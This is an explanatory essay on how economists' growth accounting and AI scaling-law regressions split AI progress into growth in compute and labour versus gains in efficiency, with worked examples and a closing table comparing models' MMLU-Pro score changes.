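# Measuring AI progress: growth in compute and labour versus output per unit of input

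## What counts as an input, an output and efficiency

AI systems improve partly because developers put more into them, mainly computing power ("compute") and researchers' time, and partly because developers learn to get more out of each unit of compute. Economists divide growth in a country's output the same way, into the part that comes from extra machines and workers and the part that comes from making better use of them. Researchers who study AI progress have borrowed this method, called growth accounting, to estimate how large each part is.

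OpenAI's language models illustrate the division. A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. GPT-2, from 2019, could write coherent paragraphs. GPT-3, from 2020, could pick up a new task from a few examples. Their designs are nearly the same, but OpenAI trained GPT-3 with roughly a hundred times as much compute. For years, OpenAI increased training compute by about that much with each numbered generation, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI and the abilities of the resulting models.

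OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, builds on the GPT-2 and GPT-3 architectures and has 21 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that it does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with the same amount of training compute. Reaching that score with GPT-3's methods would have taken far more compute, and Ho puts the implied efficiency gain at around 2 to 5 times per year. Over the five years between the two models, that compounds to a gain of about 30-fold to about 3,000-fold, so the size of the gain is very uncertain even in this seemingly clean comparison.

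How much of AI's progress resembles the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and how much the step from GPT-3 to gpt-oss-20b, depends partly on what counts as compute and what counts as progress.

### How developers build a language model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer runs a very large body of text and code through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next token better. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but makes a poor assistant. Post-training consists of fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models", which work through a long chain of intermediate steps before they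 answer.

Until then, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training, by Epoch AI's estimate. Reasoning training changed that ratio because it improved models so much for the compute it used. In a joint essay, Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind compare OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, an early reasoning model that was probably built on top of it. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose from 48% to 77%, although the extra training likely took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Some of that rise comes from o1 spending longer on each question. Still, they argue that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have barely raised the score.

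Labour is an input at every stage. Researchers design the architecture, select and clean the data, write the tasks and graders for reinforcement learning, and decide which experiments to run. None of this work appears in a count of arithmetic operations. When a team finds a better mix of training data, the model improves while its compute stays the same, so a measure that counts only compute as an input treats the team's labour as efficiency. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* lists the inputs to AI research as coding agents, data, human labour and compute. Coding agents are hard to classify because they do researchers' work but run on compute.

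### Training, experiment and inference compute

The usual unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. An Nvidia H800 chip can do at most about 10^15 of these a second. If a developer runs H800s at a quarter of their peak speed and rents them for $2 an hour each, a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million.

Training compute is the number of operations in the run that produces a released model. Most studies use this figure because outsiders can estimate it from the model's size and the amount of data it was trained on. It excludes experiment compute, which is used for trial runs, tests of new ideas and models that are never released. It also excludes inference compute, which a finished model uses each time it answers or works on a task.

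Counting only final training runs leaves out much of the compute that AI companies use. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three companies spent on research and development compute with the estimated cost of their final training runs. The final runs made up 9.6% of the total at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the stock exchange. The final runs' share of operations is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Inference is a further expense, on which OpenAI spent $1.8 billion in 2024, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected.

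Whether a model counts as an efficiency gain can depend on whether the input is training compute or all research and development compute. GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but outperformed it on many useful tasks, such as coding. Epoch AI roughly estimates that new post-training methods let a developer cut pretraining spending from $200 million to $20 million and get the same performance, with post-training spending staying at $2 million. Measured by training compute, GPT-5 is a large efficiency gain. But OpenAI's projected spending on all research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, and developing GPT-5 likely took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5.

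### Pretraining loss and the basic scaling law

Pretraining has its own measure of output, the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. At each point in a text it has not seen before, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the whole text, so lower is better. Using natural logarithms, a model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it nine tenths would have a loss of 0.11. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* puts the loss on the company's own code at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4.

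Loss falls with compute in a regular way, and researchers describe the pattern with a fitted formula, a scaling law. The simplest version is:

loss = E + k × C^(−α)

C is training compute. E is the floor on the loss, set by the part of the text that no model could predict. The constant k sets how far a given method's loss is above that floor at a given amount of compute. The exponent α, a positive number well below 1, sets how quickly extra compute closes the gap. If α is 0.1, for example, ten times the compute removes 21% of the gap between the loss and E, and another factor of ten removes 21% of what remains. Each further cut of the same proportion takes ten times as much compute as the one before, so developers have had to grow compute exponentially to keep loss falling steadily.

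The same formula can describe better methods. If a new method reaches every level of loss with half the compute, training with C now gives the loss that used to require 2C. Researchers call training compute multiplied by efficiency "effective compute". The new method lowers k without changing α, so it halves the compute needed for small and large runs alike. A method may instead raise α, and then its advantage grows with the size of the run.

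OpenAI itself describes shortcomings of loss as a measure of output. Nobody knows the value of E, the floor on loss, and close to it a small fall in loss may correspond to a large gain in ability. Developers measure loss on different texts, so their figures are hard to compare. Reasoning before answering makes a model far more capable without changing its loss. Most studies of progress therefore use results on tasks: scores on single benchmarks, the Epoch Capabilities Index (which pools many benchmarks into one number), or the length of task that a model can complete.

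### How fast the inputs are growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Most of this growth comes from higher spending and the rest from better hardware. Training costs rise by a factor of about 3.5 a year and chip performance per dollar by about 1.5, which multiply to roughly 5. Improvements in chip performance per dollar therefore count as more input if input is measured in FLOP, but as higher efficiency if it is measured in dollars.

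The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than training compute. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. Total AI computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the share of the world's AI computing capacity used by each frontier run would roughly double every year, which cannot continue for long.

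The fivefold figure describes the runs that use the most compute, and these do not always yield the best models. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than 3 times its training compute. Crediting the progress of those years to fivefold annual growth in compute therefore combines the compute growth of one set of models with the performance of another.

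### Frontier measures and fixed-capability measures

Progress can mean two things. A frontier measure tracks how much better the best available model gets each year. A fixed-capability measure tracks how fast the compute or money needed to reach a given level of performance falls.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) shows that one improvement in efficiency has two effects. On a plot of performance against investment, it shifts the curve left, so developers with smaller budgets can reach a given level of performance (the "access effect"), and up, so every developer gets more from its existing budget (the "performance effect"). The paper follows one capability across three developers of different sizes. The largest investor reaches it first. After further efficiency gains, a developer with a moderate budget reaches it too, but by then the largest investor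 has reached a better one.

The two measures can give different results when a developer copies an existing model's abilities. In distillation, a small "student" model is trained on the outputs of a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. On a fixed-capability measure, that is a gain of more than thirtyfold. It did not advance the frontier, because the student needed a teacher that had already been trained. Ho argues more generally that if the largest run so far used 10^25 FLOP, distillation can reproduce its abilities with less compute, but can't help anyone get greater abilities from another 10^25 FLOP. An estimate of how fast the compute needed for existing capabilities falls can therefore overstate how much efficiency contributes to new ones.

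### Three answers

Many researchers think AI progress comes mostly from added inputs. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made an early case for this view in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that use growing computation had repeatedly beaten methods that built in human knowledge, in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. A recent statistical study, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), attributes 80% to 90% of frontier performance on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, to compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines competition between companies and similarly concludes that efficiency helps developers with little compute, but probably not enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage.

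Others think that efficiency contributes as much as compute, or more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates in which the compute needed for a set level of performance halves every six to eight months, a gain of roughly 3 to 4 times a year. Ho's own best guess, which includes post-training, is about 10 times a year. That would put efficiency ahead of the fivefold growth in compute, but Ho's 80% interval runs from 2 to 50, and at the bottom of that range compute would be well ahead. Differences between individual developers can also be large. The start-up Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese system, with about a fiftieth of the FLOP, which is around half of what GPT-3's pretraining used. Even the "Secret Sauce" study found that some developers of smaller models were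 up to 61 times as compute-efficient as others.

The question may also have no single answer, because compute and efficiency depend on each other. Some innovations save more compute the larger the run. Ho cites experiments in which the advantage of the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, over an older design grows with compute. If a developer adopts such a method and then scales up, measured efficiency rises every year without any new invention, and it is unclear whether to credit the method or the scaling. Finding new methods also takes a great deal of experiment compute, because many ideas that look good in small trials fail in large ones. Efficiency gains therefore depend partly on experiment compute, which training compute does not include.

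### Why forecasters need the split

More compute requires chips, power stations, buildings and money, all of which have visible limits. In an interview for Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI called it unrealistic to release a model with a hundred times more compute every two years, since capacity would have to grow tenfold annually. A hundredfold step every three years might be feasible, but it still needs about fivefold growth a year. Efficiency does not follow a construction schedule, so it can jump when someone has a good idea or stall for reasons that nobody outside a laboratory would see.

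If added inputs drive most AI progress, a further slowdown in chip supply would slow that progress too. If efficiency drives most of it, models would keep improving on existing hardware, and laws that identify dangerous models by their training compute would miss more of them each year. If the two depend on each other, a compute shortage would also slow efficiency gains, though perhaps only after a delay. What to expect when AI systems take over AI research depends on the same question. Automated researchers could raise efficiency within months, much faster than anyone can build chip factories, unless those gains only appear in larger training runs.

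## How growth accounting splits growth into inputs and a residual

Economists faced the problem of separating inputs from efficiency in the 1950s, when they had assembled long records of US output and of the labour and capital used to produce it. Output had grown much faster than the inputs. Robert Solow's 1957 paper "Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function" set out what is still the standard method for measuring the difference. Most of the method's logic carries over to AI, but several of its assumptions fit AI poorly.

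### Solow's method

Solow started from a production function, a formula for how much an economy can produce with given inputs:

Y = A × F(K, L)

Y is output, K is the stock of capital (machines, buildings and so on) and L is hours of labour. The function F gives the output that K and L would produce with the methods of a base year, and A is a multiplier for everything else. If A rises by 10%, the same capital and labour produce 10% more. Nobody can observe A, so Solow calculated it from quantities that statisticians record.

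He began by turning the formula into growth rates:

growth of Y = growth of A + (e_K × growth of K) + (e_L × growth of L)

The weight e_K is the elasticity of output with respect to capital, meaning the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1% and nothing else changes. The weight e_L is the elasticity of output with respect to labour.

Nobody can observe the elasticities either, but prices reveal them if markets are competitive. A firm keeps renting machines until the last one adds only as much to revenue as it costs, so the rental price equals the value of what one more machine produces. Multiply that price by the number of machines, divide by the value of total output, and the result is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. This share equals e_K. By the same reasoning, labour's share of income equals e_L. That leaves only one unknown:

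growth of A = growth of Y − (capital's share × growth of K) − (labour's share × growth of L)

Suppose output grows by 3.5% a year, capital by 4% and labour by 1%, and capital receives 30% of income. Capital then accounts for 1.2 points of the growth and labour for 0.7, which leaves 1.6 points. Economists call this remainder the Solow residual, or growth in total factor productivity.

Solow applied the method to the United States from 1909 to 1949. Output per hour of work roughly doubled, from $0.623 to $1.275 in constant prices, and A rose by 81%, or about 1.5% a year. He divided the 1949 figure by 1.81 to remove the rise in A. This gave $0.705, his estimate of what an hour of work would have produced with the capital of 1949 and the methods of 1909. He therefore attributed about 8 cents of the 65-cent increase, or one eighth, to capital and the rest to technical change.

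The residual measures more than the "technical change" it was named for. In *Total Factor Productivity*, a history of the idea, Hulten (2001) explains that it includes better technology and organisation, but also measurement errors, omitted inputs and any mistakes in the assumed production function. It also leaves out some technology. Corporate research uses labour and capital that statisticians have usually counted as inputs already, so strictly the residual records only the improvements that cost nothing.

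### What the residual contains

A year before Solow's paper, Abramovitz (1956), in *Resource and Output Trends in the United States Since 1870*, compared the decade 1869–78 with 1944–53. Net output per person roughly quadrupled between them, while his combined index of labour and capital per person rose by only 14%, so output per unit of input must have risen by about 250%. Abramovitz called this result "some sort of measure of our ignorance about the causes of economic growth", because economists knew little about why output per unit of input had risen.

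He had two reservations about his own figure. First, it depended on how he weighted labour and capital. When he used their incomes in the 1870s instead of the 1920s as weights, inputs per person rose by 44% and the productivity gain fell to 175%. Second, official statistics missed some inputs. Spending on education, health and research uses resources now to raise output later, as spending on a factory does, but statisticians did not count it as capital.

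Jorgenson and Griliches (1967), in *The Explanation of Productivity Change*, took up the second point and argued that careful measurement would make the residual almost vanish. They studied the American private economy from 1945 to 1965. Their initial figures had output growing by 3.49% a year and inputs by 1.83%, with a residual of 1.60%. They then corrected the figures in stages. The three largest corrections were these:

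- **Hours of use.** They took account of how intensively people and machines worked, inferring the use of machinery from data on electric motors. This cut the residual from 1.41% to 0.96%.
- **Types of capital.** They weighted each kind of capital by what it would cost to rent for a year instead of what it cost to buy. A machine that wears out quickly costs more to rent, relative to its price, than a building does. The residual fell to 0.58%.
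- **Types of labour.** They weighted hours of work by the wages of workers with different amounts of schooling, so a better-educated workforce counted as more labour. The residual fell to 0.10%.

After Jorgenson and Griliches corrected their measurements, growth in inputs explained 97% of growth in output, up from 52%. They thought people accumulate knowledge by paying for it, as with any other capital, so the result did not mean that knowledge had stopped growing.

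Their result was fragile. When they started the calculation in 1953 instead of 1945, the same corrections left a residual of 0.72%. Hulten recounts that the economist Edward Denison, who had given advances in knowledge a much larger role, later traced part of the disagreement to the choice of years and part to the adjustment based on electric motors. Once Denison removed both differences, their residual was far from zero. Hulten finds no clear consensus in the decades of work that followed.

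Both sides were describing the same economy, but they differed partly over whether to count a factory that runs its machines for more hours as using more capital or as using its capital better. The size of a residual always depends on such decisions, and estimates of AI efficiency involve many of them.

### Quantities or prices: the dispute over Singapore

Singapore's output grew by about 8% a year between 1970 and 1990. Alwyn Young applied the standard method and found no productivity growth, with estimates averaging −0.5% a year over those two decades. Singapore had grown by investing heavily and putting more people to work. According to *Markups, Returns to Scale, and Productivity*, a study of Singapore's manufacturers, Paul Krugman argued in 1994 that there had been no East Asian miracle, because capital accumulation explained all of Singapore's growth. He also expected such growth to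 slow, since no country can keep raising the share of its income that it invests. Forecasters now make a similar argument about AI companies and compute.

Hsieh (2002), in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?*, measured prices instead of quantities. His estimates of productivity growth in Singapore average 1.8% a year, more than two percentage points above Young's. The two approaches gave similar results for South Korea and Hong Kong.

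The price method rests on an accounting identity, which Barro (1998), in *Notes on Growth Accounting*, uses to derive it in a few lines. If all income goes to either capital or labour, then:

Y = (R × K) + (w × L)

R is the rental price of capital and w is the wage. In growth rates, this becomes:

growth of Y = capital's share × (growth of R + growth of K) + labour's share × (growth of w + growth of L)

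Moving the terms for K and L to the left-hand side leaves Solow's residual there. The right-hand side now contains only prices:

residual = (capital's share × growth of R) + (labour's share × growth of w)

Wages and rents for the same quality of labour and capital can keep rising together only if those inputs produce more. In the earlier example, output grew by 3.5%, capital by 4% and labour by 1%. If labour's 70% share of income and capital's 30% share stay constant, wages must rise by 2.5% a year and rents must fall by 0.5%. The average of these changes, weighted by income share, is 1.6%, the same as the earlier residual.

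This agreement does not depend on competitive markets because, as Barro stresses, the derivation uses only the identity. If prices don't reflect what inputs contribute, both methods are wrong by the same amount. When the methods disagree, as they did over Singapore, either the price and quantity data must conflict or the identity must leave something out.

Singapore's national accounts showed capital growing so fast that Hsieh thought the return on it should have dropped sharply, yet the returns he could observe in financial markets stayed roughly level. He concluded that the accounts overstated the growth of capital. Barro points out that anyone who accepts those returns can infer a slower-growing capital stock, put it into Solow's formula and get Hsieh's answer.

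Fernald and Neiman (2011) instead found that the identity left out some of Singapore's income, which was neither wages nor the normal return on capital but pure profit earned by firms with market power. This profit was shrinking relative to the capital stock. The government also gave favoured firms subsidies and tax breaks, which made their capital cheaper than market returns suggested, while Hsieh's prices applied only to firms without this help. Allowing for both the profit and the government support, Fernald and Neiman estimated that Singapore's technology growth was slightly negative, close to what Young had found. Their estimate is somewhat uncertain because they had incomplete data on the favoured firms' costs, but their account explains why the two methods disagreed in Singapore and agreed in South Korea and Hong Kong.

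The price method also uses the price of output. In Jorgenson and Griliches's version, productivity growth equals the growth of input prices minus the growth of output prices. Suppose the price of having an AI model do a certain task falls tenfold in a year, while the price of the compute it runs on falls by a factor of 1.5. The method gives an efficiency gain of about 6.7 times. But if the seller also halved its ratio of price to cost that year, costs fell only fivefold and the true gain is about 3.3 times. As in the Singapore case, a change in profits looks like a change in productivity. The calculation also covers inference compute, so we may learn little from it about how efficiently developers train models.

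### Effective compute and compute-equivalent gain

For AI training, the counterpart of Solow's formula has a single measured input:

capability = G(A × C)

C is training compute and A is compute efficiency relative to a base year. Their product is effective compute. G is whatever rising curve connects effective compute to the chosen measure of capability. Hulten describes the economists' version of this set-up, in which better technology makes each unit of an input count as more than one. Doubling A does exactly what doubling C does, so the income shares drop out:

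growth of effective compute = growth of C + growth of A

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a survey of forecasters by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines progress between an earlier model and a later, better one in terms of compute. The measure is how many times the earlier model's compute a team would have needed to match the later model using the methods available when the earlier one was developed, with about three months to adapt those methods to the larger run. If the later model used twice the compute, and its methods needed half as much compute for the same performance, the measure equals four.

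The residual in this system is the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose an old method scores 60 on a test with 10^24 FLOP and a new method scores 70 with the same amount. If the old method would need 3 × 10^24 FLOP to score 70, the new method's compute-equivalent gain is 3.

A method's compute-equivalent gain depends heavily on how fast performance improves with compute. In the basic scaling law, loss = E + k × C^(−α), a method that lowers k to k′ has a gain of (k/k′)^(1/α). Suppose the method shrinks the gap between the loss and its floor E by 10%. If α is 0.1, the gain is 2.9. If α is 0.063, the illustrative value in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026), the gain is 5.3, because the old method needs more extra compute to catch up when the curve is flatter. A modest error in the fitted exponent or in the estimate of E can therefore cause a large error in measured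 efficiency.

"Matching" the later model is also hard to define. Loss doesn't capture the gains from reasoning, and individual benchmarks help little when one model is far more capable than the other, because the weaker one fails nearly every question or the stronger one answers nearly all of them. METR instead imagined a panel of experts who judge the economic value of each model. Even with a detailed definition, some of its forecasters seem to have understood the term differently. When the models are several years apart, usually nobody has run the old method at anything like the required scale, so the estimate depends on extending a curve well beyond the data.

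### From growth rates to shares

Suppose training compute grows 5 times a year, as Epoch AI estimates for frontier language models, and efficiency grows 3 times. Effective compute then grows 15 times. To say what share each contributed, the contributions have to add up to the total, but 5 and 3 multiply. Their logarithms add:

log 15 = log 5 + log 3

Compute accounts for log 5 / log 15, or 59%, of the growth, and efficiency for the other 41%, whatever the base of the logarithm. Measured in doublings, compute contributes 2.3 a year and efficiency 1.6, for a total of 3.9.

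If efficiency grows 10 times a year instead, effective compute grows 50 times a year and the shares swap, with 41% for compute and 59% for efficiency. Efficiency has the larger share whenever it grows faster than compute, which grows 5 times a year. Ho's 80% interval for efficiency growth, 2 to 50 times a year, corresponds to a share of 30% to 71%.

These are shares of the growth in effective compute. People often want shares of other changes, such as the fall in loss or the rise in a benchmark score. Taking logarithms does not determine those shares, because the effect of each factor depends on the level of the other.

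Over three years at the same rates, compute grows by a factor of 125 and efficiency by a factor of 27. Suppose α is 0.1 and the gap between the loss and its floor starts at 1. If compute changes first, the gap falls to 0.617, and then to 0.444 when efficiency changes. If efficiency changes first, the gap falls to 0.719, and then to the same 0.444 when compute changes. Each factor reduces the gap more when it changes first because the gap is larger at that point.

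| Order of the changes | Compute's share of the fall | Efficiency's share of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 69% | 31% |
| Efficiency first | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Average of the two | 59% | 41% |

So compute accounts for more than two thirds of the progress or slightly less than half, although the models and their losses are identical.

Solow's estimate that technical change accounts for seven eighths of the increase in output per hour has the same weakness, because it depends on the order of the calculation. He started with the economy of 1909 and added the capital of 1949 first, then the methods of 1949. If the methods are added first, they raise output per hour from $0.623 to $1.127, and technical change accounts for 77% of the total increase instead of 87%.

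The last row of the table contains Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. A factor's Shapley value is the average amount it adds when the factors are changed one at a time, taken over every possible order. Two factors have two possible orders, three have six and five have 120. The shares always add up to the total, and two factors that have the same effect in every combination get the same share.

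For the fall in loss, the average is very close to the logarithmic shares. On benchmarks, it can hide how much of the gain depends on both factors changing together. For example, a model might score 10% on a test, 20% with either new methods or more compute alone, and 80% with both. Whichever factor is added second gets credit for 60 of the 70 points gained. The Shapley values split the gain fairly, at 35 points each, but 50 of the 70 points appear only when both factors change. With compute frozen, the score would have risen by only 10 points, not the 35 that a forecaster might expect after reading "half from compute".

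### Where AI strains the assumptions

Growth accounting assumes that all inputs have been counted. The usual AI version counts only training compute, which leaves researchers' labour, data, experiments and distillation in the residual. Jorgenson and Griliches would expect this residual to shrink considerably once those inputs were priced and included.

National statistics have a similar gap. Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, compares a company that spends $100 million on a factory with one that spends the same amount on developing its own AI model and reorganising its work around it. Statisticians record the factory as investment, but treat much of the second company's spending as running costs.

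Compute is the one input that AI researchers do count, but its measured growth depends on the unit, even when neither unit is dollars. If a developer switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic and its chips perform twice as many operations per second, its input doubles in FLOP but stays the same in chip-hours. Lu proposes counting "logical compute", the work that a standard model would need if it used all its parameters at one level of precision. Lower-precision arithmetic and designs that use only some of their parameters for each token would then count as more efficient ways of supplying that work. Lu argues that without a fixed reference, engineering gains tend to be hidden by changes in how compute is defined. The convention is reasonable, but a study that uses it will get a different residual from one that counts the operations actually performed.

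The formula G(A × C) also assumes that a better method multiplies compute by the same factor at every scale, so A has no single value for methods that save more in larger runs. Suppose a new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 2 in a small run and 4 in a large one. A developer measures a gain of 2 if it adopts the method before scaling up, but 4 if it scales up first. Economists call this dependence on the order of steps "path dependence", and taking logarithms does not remove it. Jorgenson and Griliches discuss the conditions that rule it out, as does Hulten. According to Hulten, a residual has one definite value only if a well-behaved production function lies behind the data, which is seldom more than approximately true in real economies.

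Efficiency may depend on the growth of inputs in a second way. Barro describes a model in which firms learn by investing and the lessons spread to other firms at once. An extra machine then raises output everywhere, but its owner collects only part of the benefit, so capital's share of income understates its contribution to output. The difference ends up in the ordinary residual, where it is counted as technical progress. Part of the AI residual may likewise be a delayed effect of experiment compute. Barro considers growth accounting most useful when the forces that drive inputs are largely separate from those that drive technology, but in AI the same few companies pay for both, often out of the same budget.

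Finally, Solow could infer the elasticities from market prices, but AI researchers cannot. Companies sell tokens and subscriptions, but benchmark points and reductions in loss have no market price, so researchers can't use prices to work out how much capability an extra unit of training compute adds. They have to estimate it by running experiments or fitting a curve to released models. Economists have generally avoided the second approach. As Barro explains, when inputs and technology grow together, a regression tends to attribute to the inputs improvements that came from technology, and errors in measuring the inputs distort the estimates further. Both problems are severe for AI models, because training compute has grown and methods have improved almost every year, and the compute figures for many leading models are outsiders' estimates.

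## Statistical estimates from the record of released models

Most published estimates of AI efficiency come from fitting a curve to data in which inputs and technology grew together, an approach that economists have avoided. Researchers use it because the data are easy to collect. A released model comes with a date, some test results and often enough detail to estimate its training compute, while retraining old and new models at full size would be very expensive.

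### Early estimates from image recognition

The first estimates used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet, a neural network, was the best image classifier of 2012. Hernandez and Brown (2020) rebuilt 15 popular open-source models to find the least compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) reports that they found a 44-fold fall. That is a halving every 16 months, or an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year.

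This is a fixed-capability measure, and the estimate depends heavily on which capability the researcher fixes. An early method needs only a little extra compute to reach an easy standard, so later methods seem to save little. The early method may never reach a hard standard, however much compute it uses, so later methods seem to account for nearly all the progress. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that the estimated pace could vary about tenfold between an easy threshold and a hard one. The estimate also depends on the task. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Hernandez and Brown also found that a 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 translation model with 61 times less compute, an efficiency gain of almost 4 times a year.

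Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a single formula to over a hundred ImageNet models, so they didn't have to pick a threshold. They found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Using Shapley values, they attributed about 45% of the progress to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data. These shares are round figures from the middle of wide ranges. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues report this study's range for algorithms as 25% to 70%.

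### Adding time to the scaling law

The formula is an extension of the basic scaling law. If efficiency grows at a constant rate g, a run that uses C operations in year t has an effective compute of C × e^(gt), so:

loss = E + k × (C × e^(gt))^(−α)

Moving E to the left and taking natural logarithms gives an equation that a standard regression can fit:

log(loss − E) = log k − α × log C − (α × g) × t

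The regression estimates two slopes. The first, α, measures how much lower the loss is for models with more compute and the same date. The second, α × g, measures how much lower the loss is for newer models with the same compute. Dividing the second by the first gives g, the growth rate of efficiency.

If both slopes are 0.1, then g is 1, so efficiency grows 2.7 times a year and the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.3 months. If the compute slope is really 0.2 and the date slope stays at 0.1, efficiency grows only 1.65 times a year and the halving takes twice as long. Underestimating the compute slope therefore overstates efficiency growth.

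Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied this design to language models, with separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

loss = E + A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

Here a and b are the growth rates of efficiency in using parameters and data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rate of compute efficiency is a + b.

"Algorithmic progress in language models" collected over 400 models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on three standard bodies of text, 231 of which had all the necessary information. It tested about 90 versions of a formula for predicting a model's loss, checking each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. In the preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means it fell by a factor of about 2.7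 a year. The ten best versions together gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

They also estimated that the Transformer was equivalent to a 7.2-fold increase in compute over earlier architectures, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. On a logarithmic scale, it accounted for about a fifth of the efficiency gains over nine years.

### Why compute still contributed more

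The same study attributes 60% to 95% of the improvement in language models to added compute and 5% to 40% to algorithms. This is compatible with efficiency doubling every eight or nine months because compute grew even faster, doubling about every 6 months. Compute therefore doubled 8.4 times for every 6 doublings of efficiency, so its share of the growth in effective compute was 8.4 / 14.4, or 58%. The totals for 2014 to 2023 give the same share. Efficiency grew about 22,000-fold and compute about a million-fold, so compute accounts for 58% of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

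The range of 60% to 95% comes from a different calculation. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues took pairs of well-known models and used Shapley values to divide the improvement from one model to the other between scale and better methods. Larger models and datasets account for 59% of the improvement from a 2012 network to a 2016 one, and for 81% of the improvement from the 2012 network to GPT-3. They account for 95% of the improvement from a 2018 Transformer to GPT-2, which OpenAI released a year later. Methods had little time to improve in that year, but OpenAI greatly increased the size of the model and its training data.

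The difference between image recognition and language is also smaller than it looks from the headline shares. Erdil and Besiroglu count data separately from compute, while the language study counts both as scaling. Adding the 10% for data to the 45% for compute in image recognition gives 55% for scaling, slightly below the 58% for language.

The 22,000-fold figure needs more caution than the rate behind it. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues got it by extending the trend over nine years, and they note that no pair of models in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain. Nobody trained a model with 2014 methods and 2023 levels of compute, and small-scale experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) showed far smaller gains.

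### Adding the developer

Some developers are more efficient than others at any given date, but a time term treats them all as equally efficient. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson therefore added the developer to the regression. They used 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with MMLU-Pro scores corrected for guessing.

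A score can't rise above 100%, so they converted each one to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. Their equation is:

log-odds of score = constant + β × log10(C) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The period effect captures progress that all developers share. It takes one value for each of three periods of nine months to a year. The developer effect captures a company's lasting advantage, and the model effect is what remains. The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times as much compute would raise a model from 50% to 69%.

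Dividing any of the other effects by β converts it into orders of magnitude of compute. The effect for the last period is 0.69, and 10^(0.69/0.79) is about 7.5, so models from the last period needed about 7.5 times less compute than models from the first to get the same score. The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, so shared efficiency grew by a factor of about 3.5 a year. But the effect for the middle period is 0.70, which places the whole gain before mid-2024. The errors (0.13 to 0.18) are too large to tell whether growth then paused or was steady throughout.

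Mertens and colleagues then used the regression to compare two pairs of models. The first pair is Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and GPT-4.5, the best in the last. The second is Google's Flan UL2, an early model that scored at least 15%, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B, the smallest later model from a major developer that did so.

| | Best model | Smallest model above 15% |
|---|---|---|
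| Change in score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Change in training compute | up about 5,000-fold | down 50-fold |
| Contribution of compute (log-odds) | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Contribution of shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Contribution of the developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Contribution of the individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change (log-odds, rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

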